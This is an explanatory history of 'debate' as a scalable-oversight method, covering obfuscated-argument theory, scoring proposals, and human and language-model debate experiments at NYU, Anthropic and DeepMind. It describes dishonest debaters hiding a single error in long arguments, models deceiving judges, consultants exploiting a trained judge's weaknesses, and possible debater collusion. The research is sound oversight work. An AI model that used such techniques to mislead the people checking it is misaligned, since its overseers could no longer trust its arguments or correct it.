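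In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs may be exponentially long. The team also thought it helped in practice. But the theoretical result, like the 2018 result, assumes debaters with unlimited computation.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes found the limits of that assumption while playing both sides of a debate about whether water would squirt equally far from two pipes. Barnes was sure it would without friction, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side had an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, and Barnes could not find the mistake in it.

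Barnes and Christiano concluded in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020) that dishonest debaters could often produce obfuscated arguments. Such an argument contains a fatal error but is so long that neither debater can find it with the effort available, even though both may know that the conclusion is false.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. An honest debater who picks a step at random has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing the error. Repeatedly halving the argument doesn't improve those odds, because it takes about ten halvings to reach a single step and the debater has to guess the right half every time. The judge would need about 3,000 debates to have a 95% chance of finding the error this way, while checking all 1,000 steps would be certain to find it.

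The number of false steps matters as much as the argument's length. If the conclusion could be wrong only when at least 50 steps were false, 60 random checks would be enough for a 95% chance of finding a false step. Debate can therefore handle long arguments whose conclusions hold despite a few mistakes.

Barnes and Christiano described a way to hide a single error in an argument. A debater who wants to defend a false claim, F, picks a statement, A, that seems about equally likely to be true or false, and argues that A is true and that A implies F. If A is false, the first part is wrong, and if A is true, the second part is wrong, because a true statement cannot imply a false one. Exactly one part is wrong, but nobody knows which. The debater then defends each part in the same way with a new statement, giving four parts with one error. After ten rounds there are 1,024 parts, only one of which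 is wrong.

Their other illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes nobody has published. The dishonest debater says that it has no prime factors below some number X and none above X. The honest debater can prove that it has factors, with a standard test that does not reveal them, but cannot say which half of the claim is false without finding a factor. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate, since a judge could see that checking the test is far easier than finding the factors, but they found the physics arguments harder to tell apart.

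The judge cannot reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest arguments about physics, and each had around 30 claims when it was less than half complete. A dishonest debater can say that such an argument must contain an error somewhere, which is also what an honest debater says of an obfuscated one. Accepting every argument in which nobody finds an error would let false arguments win, but rejecting an argument whenever one side suspects an error would make true ones lose.

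The evidence that this would happen often is only suggestive. Barnes and Christiano thought they could build such arguments for every physics question they had studied. But they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the errors, and Barnes told Filan that they had written some of the arguments and "eyeballed them". Barnes expected such arguments to be harder to spot in an unfamiliar field. One about mechanics might look "a bit fishy", but Barnes would have no idea what a reasonable argument in quantum physics looks like.

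### What this meant for the 2018 proof

The original proof assumes that the honest debater has unlimited computation, so it always knows which half of a false claim to attack. A debater with limited computation may have to guess at every turn. In that case, finding no error on the one path the judge sees is only weak evidence that the rest of the argument is sound.

Irving and colleagues had hoped that capable AI systems would know shortcuts through problems that looked impossibly large to people, and could explain just the part of a shortcut that a judge needed to check. Barnes and Christiano came to think this too optimistic. An expert may know the answer from experience or from concepts that a layperson lacks. That knowledge may not help the expert find a mistake in an argument a layperson can follow, because the argument may be built quite differently. Barnes, for example, was certain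 that perpetual motion was impossible, but could not tell from that what was wrong with the argument about pressure.

If the debaters can do only polynomial-time computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA. This class is close to NP, but the checker may use random numbers. The proof has to be short enough for one debater to write out in full. Barnes and Christiano noted that the debaters could then just write out their whole arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read every step. Debate therefore lost most of the extra power that having an opponent provided in the 2018 theory.

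The researchers still thought debate could help people check arguments too long to follow unaided, as long as the arguments were small compared with the computation spent on training. They doubted this would cover many important decisions. One way forward was to find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate errors. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) is part of later work that pursues this approach formally.

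Barnes and Christiano were more interested in checking what a model has learned from data, which debate does badly. A debater who relies on a rule of thumb that worked in millions of past cases cannot show the judge all of them. Their proposal, later called imitative generalisation, would turn such knowledge into written guidance that people can assess. Barnes gave the example of a model that learns to recognise huskies from photographs taken in snow. People who know nothing about dog breeds could still reject the instruction "look for snow" as unreasonable. Barnes said nobody had a practical version yet.

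By April 2021 Barnes had stopped working on debate and Christiano had left OpenAI. Barnes told Filan that obfuscated arguments made debate "significantly less powerful than we were hoping".

### Demski's alternative argument for debate

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski (2020), who was not on the OpenAI team, looked for a reason to trust debate that did not require splitting hard questions into checkable pieces. Demski was more concerned with a judge who believes bad arguments. Demski assumed that every bad argument has a "defeater", a reply that would show the judge what is wrong with it, and that every bad defeater has one too.

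In Demski's version of the game, the judge rules after each statement. A debater whose reply seems decisive gains one point, the opponent loses two, and either can concede at any time. The unequal scores are meant to discourage bluffing. Suppose the debate has a 10% chance of ending after each statement. A losing debater who bluffs gains a point at once, but has a 90% chance of being exposed. If an exposed debater loses one point, bluffing gains 0.1 points on average, so the debater does better by continuing to lie. If an exposed debater loses two points, bluffing loses 0.8 points on average, and conceding is better.

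Rohin Shah replied that the same penalty could silence an honest debater. If good arguments always have convincing but dishonest defeaters, a debater who exposes a lie risks losing two points when the opponent answers with another lie, and may prefer to say nothing. If some good arguments have no such defeaters, honest debaters can already win under ordinary zero-sum scoring. Demski conceded that the case for unequal scores was weak, but kept a more modest version of the idea, in which false replies might always exist but be harder to find in training than true ones. The outcome would then depend on how training goes, which the analysis cannot settle.

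Another commenter doubted that truth would have even this advantage. In the commenter's example, a person with a popular-science understanding of quantum mechanics has a week to prepare for a mathematical test. One superintelligent AI tries to raise the person's score and another tries to lower it, and the person does not know which is which. The commenter expected the person to do badly, because carefully chosen half-truths would be enough to ruin a fragile understanding.

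Demski thought debate with a fallible judge would probably solve only problems like those in NP, since the judge would not take claims about enormous computations on trust. A member of OpenAI's debate team objected to parts of the proposal, warning that debaters might collude once their scores no longer added up to a fixed total. But the same person also thought debaters with limited computation probably could not solve problems beyond NP, because of obfuscated arguments.

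## New York University tests debate with human debaters, 2021–2023

OpenAI's team had not published how often the judges in its physics trials reached the right answer. Samuel Bowman's language model research group at New York University (NYU) measured judges' accuracy in three debate experiments published in 2022 and 2023. People played the debaters in all three because language models could not yet argue reliably about long texts. The arguments did not help judges in the first two experiments, but in the third, judges were more accurate with two debaters than with a single consultant.

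### The QuALITY dataset

The group already had suitable questions in *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 texts, written to test how well language models understand long documents. The texts were mostly science fiction stories and averaged about 5,000 words and punctuation marks. The question writers read each text in full and earned a bonus for questions that people could not answer under time pressure.

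To check each question, the researchers gave five people 45 seconds each to skim or search the text and choose an answer, and had three to five others answer after reading the whole text with no time limit. A question counted as hard if most of the hurried readers got it wrong, and about half of the questions met that standard. On a sample of these hard questions, the majority answer of three careful readers was right 89.1% of the time. The best language model the researchers tested answered 55.4% of all the questions correctly. All eleven authors worked at NYU, and Eric and Wendy Schmidt, Samsung, Apple and the US National Science Foundation funded the work.

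In *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (2022), Bowman described the plan to test debate on these questions as "sandwiching", which means testing whether some form of help can raise a non-expert to an expert's level. The expert in this case was someone who had spent about 20 minutes reading.

### Arguments for readers in a hurry

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced freelance writers for the first experiment, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022). For each question, the researchers kept the right answer and one tempting wrong answer. One writer argued for each answer in no more than 500 characters and picked up to three short quotations as evidence. Writers earned five times as much for persuading a judge of a wrong answer as of a right one, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

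One question was what showed the humility of Si Pond, a retiring space pilot. The right answer was that Pond did not expect to be treated as a celebrity in a fashionable bar. The wrong answer was his behaviour at a banquet held to give him a gold watch. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted a real passage in which Pond would have preferred a more tangible reward, and presented this as indifference to prestige.

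The judges were 194 workers from Mechanical Turk. They had 90 seconds with the whole story, which they saw either alone, with both sides' quotations, or with both sides' quotations and arguments. Adding the quotations improved accuracy, but adding the arguments as well did not help. Accuracy was 62.5–70.2% with the story alone, 72.3–74.0% with quotations, and 67.7–71.7% with quotations and arguments, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer.

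Parrish and colleagues suggested that the arguments failed because neither writer had responded to the other. Some judges may also have mistrusted the arguments, since 21 of the 91 who answered a survey said they had ignored them, in some cases after being misled. Lack of time seems a less likely cause, because results barely differed in a pilot with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, though even two minutes may have been too short. The researchers were from NYU and Stony Brook University, and their funding came from the Schmidts, Samsung, Apple and the National Science Foundation.

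Bowman considered the result only a very slight reason to doubt that debate could work in practice. Paul Christiano replied that longer debates could probably handle these questions, and that it would be a significant finding about debate or human reasoning if they could not. Beth Barnes was less hopeful about such questions. In earlier trials with short stories, Barnes had found that people often cannot say why they think a text implies something. They infer it from style and word choice, which makes the inference hard to defend in a debate.

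The group then added a round of rebuttals, in which new writers attacked the existing arguments (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*). The researchers also chose their judges more carefully, keeping the best 16 of 32 freelancers from a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges could abstain, and the payments made abstaining worthwhile unless they were at least 60% sure.

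| What judges saw besides the story | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations, first judgement | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| Quotations and arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| Quotations, second judgement | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Quotations, arguments and rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

The small drop with arguments was not statistically significant. When the researchers changed the payments so that judges gained by abstaining unless they were 75% sure, judges gave wrong answers about 13–14% of the time with or without arguments.

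The researchers rated a sample of the arguments and rebuttals above 7 out of 10 on average, and judged that at least 85% of the rebuttals clearly responded to the other side, so poor writing does not seem to explain the result. They suspected that the questions were part of the problem, because some asked about matters such as a story's mood, where a good case could be made for either option. Barnes had described a similar difficulty. The paper, again by researchers at NYU and Stony Brook, lists no funders. Afterwards Bowman said that the group was still broadly optimistic about debate, "but not on this task", and not with such tight limits on time and discussion.

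### Debates about a hidden story

The group nevertheless used QuALITY again in 2023, with a very different procedure. Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge and recruited 19 people to take turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on NYU's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience in Jewish legal argument.

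A session worked like this:

1. The judge read the question and the two possible answers, and gave a probability for each.
2. The debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's.
3. The judge could ask questions and explain any doubts, and then gave new probabilities.
4. The debaters replied in turn. Each could write 750 characters per round, of which up to 250 could be quotations.
5. The judge either ended the debate or paid a small penalty for another round.

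The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who gave the right answer 80% after two extra rounds scored about −0.42, while one who gave it only 1% scored about −6.6 before any penalty. Scores determined leaderboard rank but not pay. In consultancy, the single adviser could write and quote twice as much per round as a debater could, so the judge received as much material as in a debate.

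The researchers also ran both formats with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in place of the human debaters and consultants, but the judges were still people.

| Format | Sessions | Judge's accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

Human debates were also about a third shorter than human consultancies. The researchers estimated that no method could score much above 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had incorrect answer keys.

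The advantage over consultancy is some evidence for debate, but not strong evidence. If the two formats were equally good, a gap this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time, and with this many sessions the true benefit could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 percentage points. The researchers began the debates in February 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June, so participants had less practice at it. The gap remained just statistically significant after they adjusted for differences between judges, but that does not rule out an effect of practice.

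An opponent might help in a debate by supplying passages that a dishonest consultant would leave out. Dishonest human consultants fooled their judges 40% of the time. In just over half of all mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get an important piece of evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Judges developed ways around this, such as asking for quotations from particular line numbers, or describing how the other answer might be true and watching how the consultant tried to disprove it.

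Many of the errors in debates looked easier to avoid. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater missed or misused important evidence, and in a third, the judge ended the debate after one round or immediately after switching which side they favored. However, better debaters would also defend wrong answers better, so fixing the honest side's mistakes would not necessarily raise accuracy.

Adding an opponent did not improve the results with GPT-4, mainly because it argued badly. About 35% of what it quoted in debates was material it had already quoted, compared with 3% for people. GPT-4 was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it acted as a consultant defending the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. This may be because a clumsy lie clearly signalled that the answer was wrong, while an honest consultant gave judges no such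 clear signal. These results cover people and one 2023 model, so they are weak evidence of how well current models debate.

The researchers worked at NYU, the AI company Cohere and Anthropic. The Schmidts, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and the National Science Foundation funded the study, and OpenAI provided free use of GPT-4.

### What could explain the change

| | Single-turn study | Two-turn study | Michael and colleagues |
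|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, within five minutes per judgement | Only what the debaters quoted |
| Exchange | One argument each | One argument and one rebuttal each | As many rounds as the judge wanted |
| Judge could ask questions | No | No | Yes |
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly trained student debaters |
| Judges | 194 online workers | 16 selected freelancers | The debaters themselves, over several months |
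| Compared with | The story and both sides' quotations | The story and both sides' quotations | One consultant |
| Effect of debate | None found | None found | 84% against 74% |

Michael and colleagues thought three of these changes mattered most. Judges could not read the story, so they had to rely on the debaters, whereas judges in the earlier studies might have learned as much from skimming. Judges could also ask about whatever confused them. And because another round was always possible, debaters had to expect an answer to any lie.

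Extra rounds alone probably do not explain the difference, since the average human debate lasted fewer than three rounds. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, NYU researchers later trained language models to debate QuALITY stories that judges could not see, and the judges were as accurate after one turn as after two. The third explanation is still possible, because the prospect of another round could discourage lying even in a debate that ends early.

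The comparison also changed, so the results are less contradictory than they look. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the story and the best quotations from both sides. Michael and colleagues tested whether two debaters are better than one possibly dishonest adviser. An opponent may be useful mainly for finding the right quotations, while the arguments around them add little.

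The 2023 experiment did not test this possibility. Judges began close to 50%, so most of the rise to 84% could have come from the quotations, as could debate's lead over consultancy. Consultants revealed more of the story on average (5.8%, against 3.5% in debates), so the amount quoted does not explain the lead, but only judges of debates saw passages chosen by both sides. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a group of judges who saw both sides' quotations without arguments, or a double consultancy for comparison.

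The studies also cannot separate the effect of the new rules from that of the new participants. Student debaters who practised for months and reviewed their mistakes together might have done better than freelancers even under the 2022 rules. All three studies used stories, and the speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a later talk about this research, named the single domain as a caveat.

### Bowman's version of debate

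By the 2023 study, the work had expanded beyond the university. Bowman had begun a long leave from NYU in 2022 and was spending most of it leading a research group at Anthropic, while still advising research at NYU. In a December 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman described a joint NYU and Anthropic agenda that grew out of the 2018 proposal and later work by Irving, Askell, Barnes and others.

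The agenda had a narrower aim than the original proposal, in which a judge could trust a claim because a capable opponent had failed to refute it. Bowman wanted judges to decide only when they had seen a fully satisfactory case, often one close to a proof. If the better debater left important questions open, the debate would end in a draw. Many debates could end without an answer, as long as the answers judges gave were right.

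This makes obfuscated arguments less dangerous, because a judge who cannot follow an argument can decline to rule. Michael and colleagues did not find such arguments a significant problem, though debaters could usually settle a question about a story with a few quotations. The drawback is that debate cannot answer a question if even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complicated for a person to follow. Bowman accepted this limit and said that the original vision still had open theoretical problems.

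The plan also depends on judges knowing when they have seen enough, and the NYU judges often did not. When they were at least 95% sure after a human debate, they were right only 88% of the time. Bowman found the results "somewhat reassuring and also somewhat worrying", because judges were still confidently wrong on 6% or 7% of the questions after months of practice. More training might fix this, but Bowman said that if people have blind spots that no amount of correction removes, "then none of this works".

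QuALITY was also becoming too easy a test. In a long enough debate, the debaters would eventually quote the whole story, so the judge could read it and ignore the arguments. NYU researchers therefore wrote GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that scientists from other fields mostly get wrong even with time to search the web. Meanwhile, researchers at Anthropic had started replacing the human debaters with the company's own language models. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* cites both the original proposal and the newer NYU and Anthropic agenda as the basis for that work.

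## Language models become the debaters, 2023–2024

GPT-4 had argued badly in New York University's trials, so Anthropic first tested whether its model, Claude 2, could debate well enough to be worth studying. Ansh Radhakrishnan described the results in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. Three larger studies followed in 2024.

### Training Claude 2 to debate at Anthropic

Radhakrishnan used QuALITY questions with two possible answers and hid the stories from the judge. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had ignored their opponents and lost track of the argument over several rounds. Each debater therefore wrote a single opening argument without seeing the other side's, so it could address objections only by anticipating them. A program checked every quotation against the story, and the judge was told to trust only the quotations that passed.

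Training used 1,586 questions and worked like this:

1. One model, a version of Claude 2, wrote an argument for each answer.
2. The judge, also a version of Claude 2, read both arguments and gave each answer a probability.
3. Reinforcement learning rewarded the winning argument and penalised the losing one by the logarithm of the odds. If the judge gave the answers 80% and 20%, the rewards were about +1.39 and −1.39.
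4. On some questions, the researchers also trained the judge to pick the right answer.

They then tested the judge on 500 other questions and compared it with a "blind" judge that had the same training but saw no arguments.

| Training step | Judge who read the arguments | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The improvement came from training the judge. Each figure is an average over debaters of different strengths, and when Radhakrishnan compared those debaters, the stronger ones did not clearly make the judge more accurate. Debaters did get better at winning, and Bowman reported a gain of about 100 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. On the usual version of that scale, a player with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

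The blind judge was right two-thirds of the time using only the wording of the questions, so the arguments added about 11 percentage points to accuracy by the end. Radhakrishnan did not test a judge with only one adviser, so the experiment cannot show whether the second argument mattered. He concluded that the protocol showed promise "in a simple and constrained setting".

### More persuasive debaters, more accurate judges

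Debate training can work only if debaters who get better at winning also make the truth easier to find. Khan, Hughes and colleagues found evidence that they do in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by making models more persuasive without retraining them. The researchers, who included Bowman and Radhakrishnan, came from University College London, the speech-recognition company Speechmatics, the MATS research training programme, Anthropic, Redwood Research and FAR AI. The paper won a best paper award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

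Khan and colleagues also hid QuALITY stories from the judge and checked quotations automatically. Their debates lasted three rounds. In each round, the two debaters wrote at the same time, up to 150 words each, and could see only the earlier rounds. As at New York University, a consultant could write twice as much per round as a debater. The debaters and consultants in the main test were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models.

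| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and answers | 48% | 60% |
| A consultant | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | Not tested |

The 21 human judges in this test made 953 judgements, but on only 47 questions. They were 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, the same gap as in the New York University experiment, where the debaters were people.

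The much larger lead with the model judge is less informative, because that judge believed the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. A judge that believes every consultant 90% of the time is right about 90% of the time when the consultant is honest and 10% when the consultant is dishonest, for an average of 50%. The 54% in the table therefore mostly reflects the judge's gullibility.

#### Choosing the most convincing draft

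The main way of making a debater more persuasive was best-of-*N* sampling:

1. The debater writes *N* drafts of its argument, with *N* set to 16 in the main test.
2. A second model, which cannot see the story, reads each draft beside a dummy reply that says only "My answer is the best choice and my opponent is wrong."
3. That model gives the probability that it would side with the debater.
4. The debater submits the draft with the highest probability.

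In one story, the narrator suspects that a man who claims to be an alien is a con artist. A debater had to argue that the narrator does not see him as a hero. A second model, which was not given the correct answer, assigned one draft of the argument a probability of 99.98% and another 95.4%, so the first was the better choice.

The researchers also tried having a model criticise each argument so that the debater could rewrite it. This helped, but less than best-of-*N* sampling with the same number of model calls.

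#### Why accuracy rose

Khan and colleagues tested whether extra persuasiveness helps the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. If it helped both equally, the judge would be no more accurate. They ran a tournament of 20 debaters, made from four models with different amounts of selection and rewriting, and gave each debater one Elo rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. Debaters were generally more persuasive when they had the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the stronger debaters.

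When two copies of the same model debate, the judge's accuracy depends on how much of an advantage a debater gets from arguing for the correct answer. On the study's rating scale, a debater with a 100-point advantage wins 64% of the time, and one with a 200-point advantage wins 76%. If stronger models get a larger advantage from arguing for the correct answer, the judge picks that answer more often when they debate, even though the debater arguing for the wrong answer has also improved.

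Quotations probably explain much of this. The story usually contains better evidence for the true answer, and a stronger debater is more likely to find it. Within each family of models, the stronger debaters used more verified quotations. In 67% of the debates that people judged wrongly, the honest debater had used evidence poorly.

In a separate test, GPT-4-Turbo judged most accurately from quotations alone, less accurately from quotations with arguments, and least accurately from arguments alone. So adding arguments to the quotations helped the liar more than the honest debater. The researchers did not repeat this test with people, but 13 of the 16 human judges who answered a survey said they mostly relied on quotations.

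Further discussion did not help either. Model judges did best after one or two rounds, and human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. This counts against the earlier suggestion from New York University that judges' questions were an important reason debate succeeded there.

More persuasive consultants made the model judge less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggested that RLHF had already made the models good at defending true answers but poor at defending false ones, so choosing the best of several drafts improved their arguments for false answers more. In a debate, arguments for false answers improve too, but the opponent can respond with better evidence.

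The human judges also had a better sense of when they were right than those at New York University, who had been overconfident. When the researchers counted only judgements made with at least 75% confidence, accuracy rose to 94% on the 65% of questions that remained. Combining up to six people's answers, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy on all the questions to 95–98%. Both results support Bowman's idea of using debate only when judges are sure, at least for questions that a few quotations can settle.

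### Nine tasks at Google DeepMind

In July 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether these results extended beyond stories. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each and collected about five million model responses.

| Type of task | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The judge cannot see a text | QuALITY; BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles; GPQA science questions, with an expert's explanation shown only to the debaters |
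| Everyone sees the same material | MMLU, exam questions in many subjects; GSM8K, school mathematics; PrOntoQA, logic puzzles; TruthfulQA, questions that invite common misconceptions; GPQA without the explanation |
| Everyone sees the same images | MMMU, college-level questions with pictures |

Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant. It also served as a judge, as did Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and the small open model Gemma 7B. Debates lasted three rounds, and in each round the debaters submitted the most persuasive of four drafts.

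Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task, though consultancy is a weak baseline. A harder test compared their accuracy after a debate with their accuracy when answering alone.

| Judge | Debate compared with the judge alone, text hidden | Same comparison, no hidden text or images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
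| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

The two middle rows matter most, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters, which were copies of it. GPT-3.5's improvement without hidden text was barely statistically significant, and one such result among several comparisons is weak evidence. On the questions with pictures, where only Gemini 1.5 Pro could act as judge, debate made no clear difference.

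The judge's reasoning was often at fault. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, 12 on PrOntoQA's logic puzzles and 12 on TruthfulQA questions. One PrOntoQA puzzle is to decide whether a list of facts, including that Fae is a cat, implies that Fae is not herbivorous. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. In half of the TruthfulQA debates, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater exploited the ambiguity.

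Kenton and colleagues suspected that training had prepared the judges to answer questions rather than weigh arguments, and suggested training them specifically to judge debates. Asking the judges to reason step by step before deciding did not help and sometimes made them less accurate.

When the text was hidden from the judges, they were slightly more accurate with stronger debaters. On tasks without hidden text, the debaters differed less in strength and judges' accuracy barely changed. The increase that Khan and colleagues had found on QuALITY may therefore not extend far beyond tasks with hidden text. Three rounds of debate were no better than one, and choosing from four drafts seemed to make debaters more persuasive without making judges more accurate. The researchers called both results mildly negative signs for debate as a training method.

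### When the AI chooses its side

Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, which Roger had said debate should have to beat, and its counterpart, *open debate*, in which one debater picks an answer and the other has to defend the alternative.

The researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly and treated its answer as its choice. They then reused the existing consultancies and debates instead of running new ones, picking out the side that had defended that answer. The chosen answer was right 88% of the time when there was a hidden text, 84% without one, and 71% on the questions with pictures.

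In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to believe the consultant when its choice was wrong as when it was right. Open debate made them slightly less likely to accept a right choice but much more likely to reject a wrong one.

This did not make judges more accurate overall. On tasks with hidden text, open consultancy scored higher. On the other tasks, the two methods were about equal for the strongest judge, and open consultancy was better for weaker judges.

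Debate can catch more errors than consultancy and still score lower, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a model chooses the right answer to 88 questions out of 100. In consultancy, the judge accepts 95% of the right choices and 80% of the wrong ones, so the judge gives the right answer to about 86 questions. In debate, the judge accepts 85% of the right choices and half of the wrong ones, which gives the right answer to about 81 questions but lets through only 6 errors instead of nearly 10.

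Which result matters depends on how people use the judgements. Someone who only wants the answer to a question would do better with open consultancy, and debate did not pass Roger's test on overall accuracy. In training, accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for being wrong, and Kenton and colleagues considered catching those errors more important. But rejecting a right answer also gives the model a bad training signal, and the experiment did not test which kind of mistake does more harm.

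### Training debaters by self-play

Kenton and colleagues wanted debaters trained on the judge's decisions, because picking the best of a few drafts is only a rough substitute for training. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael did this at New York University and published the results in September 2024 as *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*.

Their debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, in a version that could process a whole QuALITY story. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo. Before training, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time. To make it less likely to accept wrong answers, the researchers trained it on human judges' decisions from the earlier QuALITY studies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues.

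They first trained the debaters to imitate speeches by people and by GPT-4-Turbo. Self-play then worked like this:

1. The model debates a copy of itself for two rounds.
2. On one side, it writes two versions of its first speech.
3. It then writes two second speeches to follow each version, which makes four versions of the debate.
4. The judge reads all four and gives the probability that this side is right.
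5. A second speech gets the probability from its own debate as its score. A first speech gets the average from the two debates that contain it.
6. Training makes the model more likely to write the better speech in each pair.

For the last step, the researchers adapted direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO uses only the information that one response was better. Arnesen and colleagues also used how much better it was. If two speeches have scores *C*₁ and *C*₂, the model should prefer the first with probability

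*P* = σ(7*C*₁ − 7*C*₂), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

With scores of 0.8 and 0.6, the target is about 80%. With scores of 0.61 and 0.60, it is about 52%, so a trivial difference hardly changes the model. Training compares this target with the model's own preference,

*P*θ = σ(0.5[log(π(*y*₁)/π₀(*y*₁)) − log(π(*y*₂)/π₀(*y*₂))]).

Here π(*y*) is the probability that the model in training would write speech *y*, and π₀(*y*) is the same probability before self-play training. Training brings *P*θ closer to *P*. The debaters never learned which answers were correct.

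#### How much the judge improved

The researchers tested the models on 433 questions. The fully trained debater won 82.5% of the time against the version that had only imitated speeches. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when two copies of the trained model debated than with the earlier version. This effect was small but very unlikely to be due to chance. Anthropic's 2023 experiment had found no clear effect of this kind.

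Consultants also became more convincing with training, but the judge did not become more accurate. To find out why debate did better, the researchers compared four ways of presenting the arguments and averaged the results over models at different stages of training.

| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| One consultant for each answer, judged separately, with the results averaged | 72% |
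| Both consultants side by side (double consultancy) | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

At most 2 points of the 9-point difference between the first and last rows came from anything specific to debate. Refutation probably contributed little to those 2 points, since one-round debates worked just as well.

In one debate about why a family was travelling, one side said they were missionaries and the other said they wanted to make money. Each accused the other of misreading a character's words. The judge could not read the rest of the scene to see who was right, so the accusations did little to help.

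Training against an opponent may still have improved what the models learned. During training, debaters came to quote almost twice as many words from the story, while consultants seemed to quote less. By the end, 98% of what a consultant quoted in its second speech repeated quotes from its first. An unsupported claim is probably less convincing beside a well-supported one, so debate training gave models more reason to find evidence.

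The researchers also had GPT-4o, which had not been trained to judge debates, decide the same contests. It ranked the debaters almost exactly as the trained judge did, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation for consultants was only 0.51, which suggests they had partly learned to exploit the trained judge's weaknesses.

### The argument over hidden text

In all four studies, debate succeeded most clearly when the judge could not see the text being debated. Hiding a text is a poor stand-in for the debaters' greater ability, because a judge who lacks information needs different help from one who cannot follow the reasoning. Someone who has not read a story can often answer a question about it after seeing the right paragraph, but reading every line of a proof may not help someone who cannot follow it. In the DeepMind study, every judge, even Gemma 7B, did better by reading the text than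 by hearing a debate about it.

The quotation checker also makes the task easier by giving the judge facts that neither debater can fake. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that without it a dishonest debater could invent a different story. Kenton and colleagues doubted that people supervising a much more capable AI would have such a tool. Some of what the AI knows may come from patterns in its training data that no source states.

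Hidden-text experiments also leave out much of what the 2018 proposal aimed to achieve. Irving and colleagues expected debaters to expose flaws in each other's reasoning, but further rounds of debate made little or no difference in these experiments. The judges also didn't have to follow arguments from debaters more capable than themselves. GPT-4-Turbo judged copies of itself in the main model test by Khan and colleagues, and a much smaller model in the New York University study. A judge can do well under these conditions without being able to supervise an AI that reasons better than it does.

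Khan and colleagues defended hiding a text from the judge mainly on practical grounds, because the other designs they had tried failed with the models of the time. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten sets of questions, it did worse than a single model answering alone on all but TruthfulQA. When Claude 2 judged debates between stronger GPT-4 debaters, its accuracy did not improve. They suspected that Claude 2 could not weigh the arguments well enough. Hiding a text let them use the best available model as the judge while still giving the debaters an advantage. It also forced the judge to use the debate, which a judge with prior knowledge of the subject can ignore.

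Long stories also usually contain passages that make a wrong answer look plausible, so models can find good arguments for it. On other question sets, models trained to be honest often conceded when they had to defend a false answer. With stories, they conceded less often. If the dishonest side always concedes, the judge scores 100%, but the experiment doesn't test whether debate can expose a determined liar.

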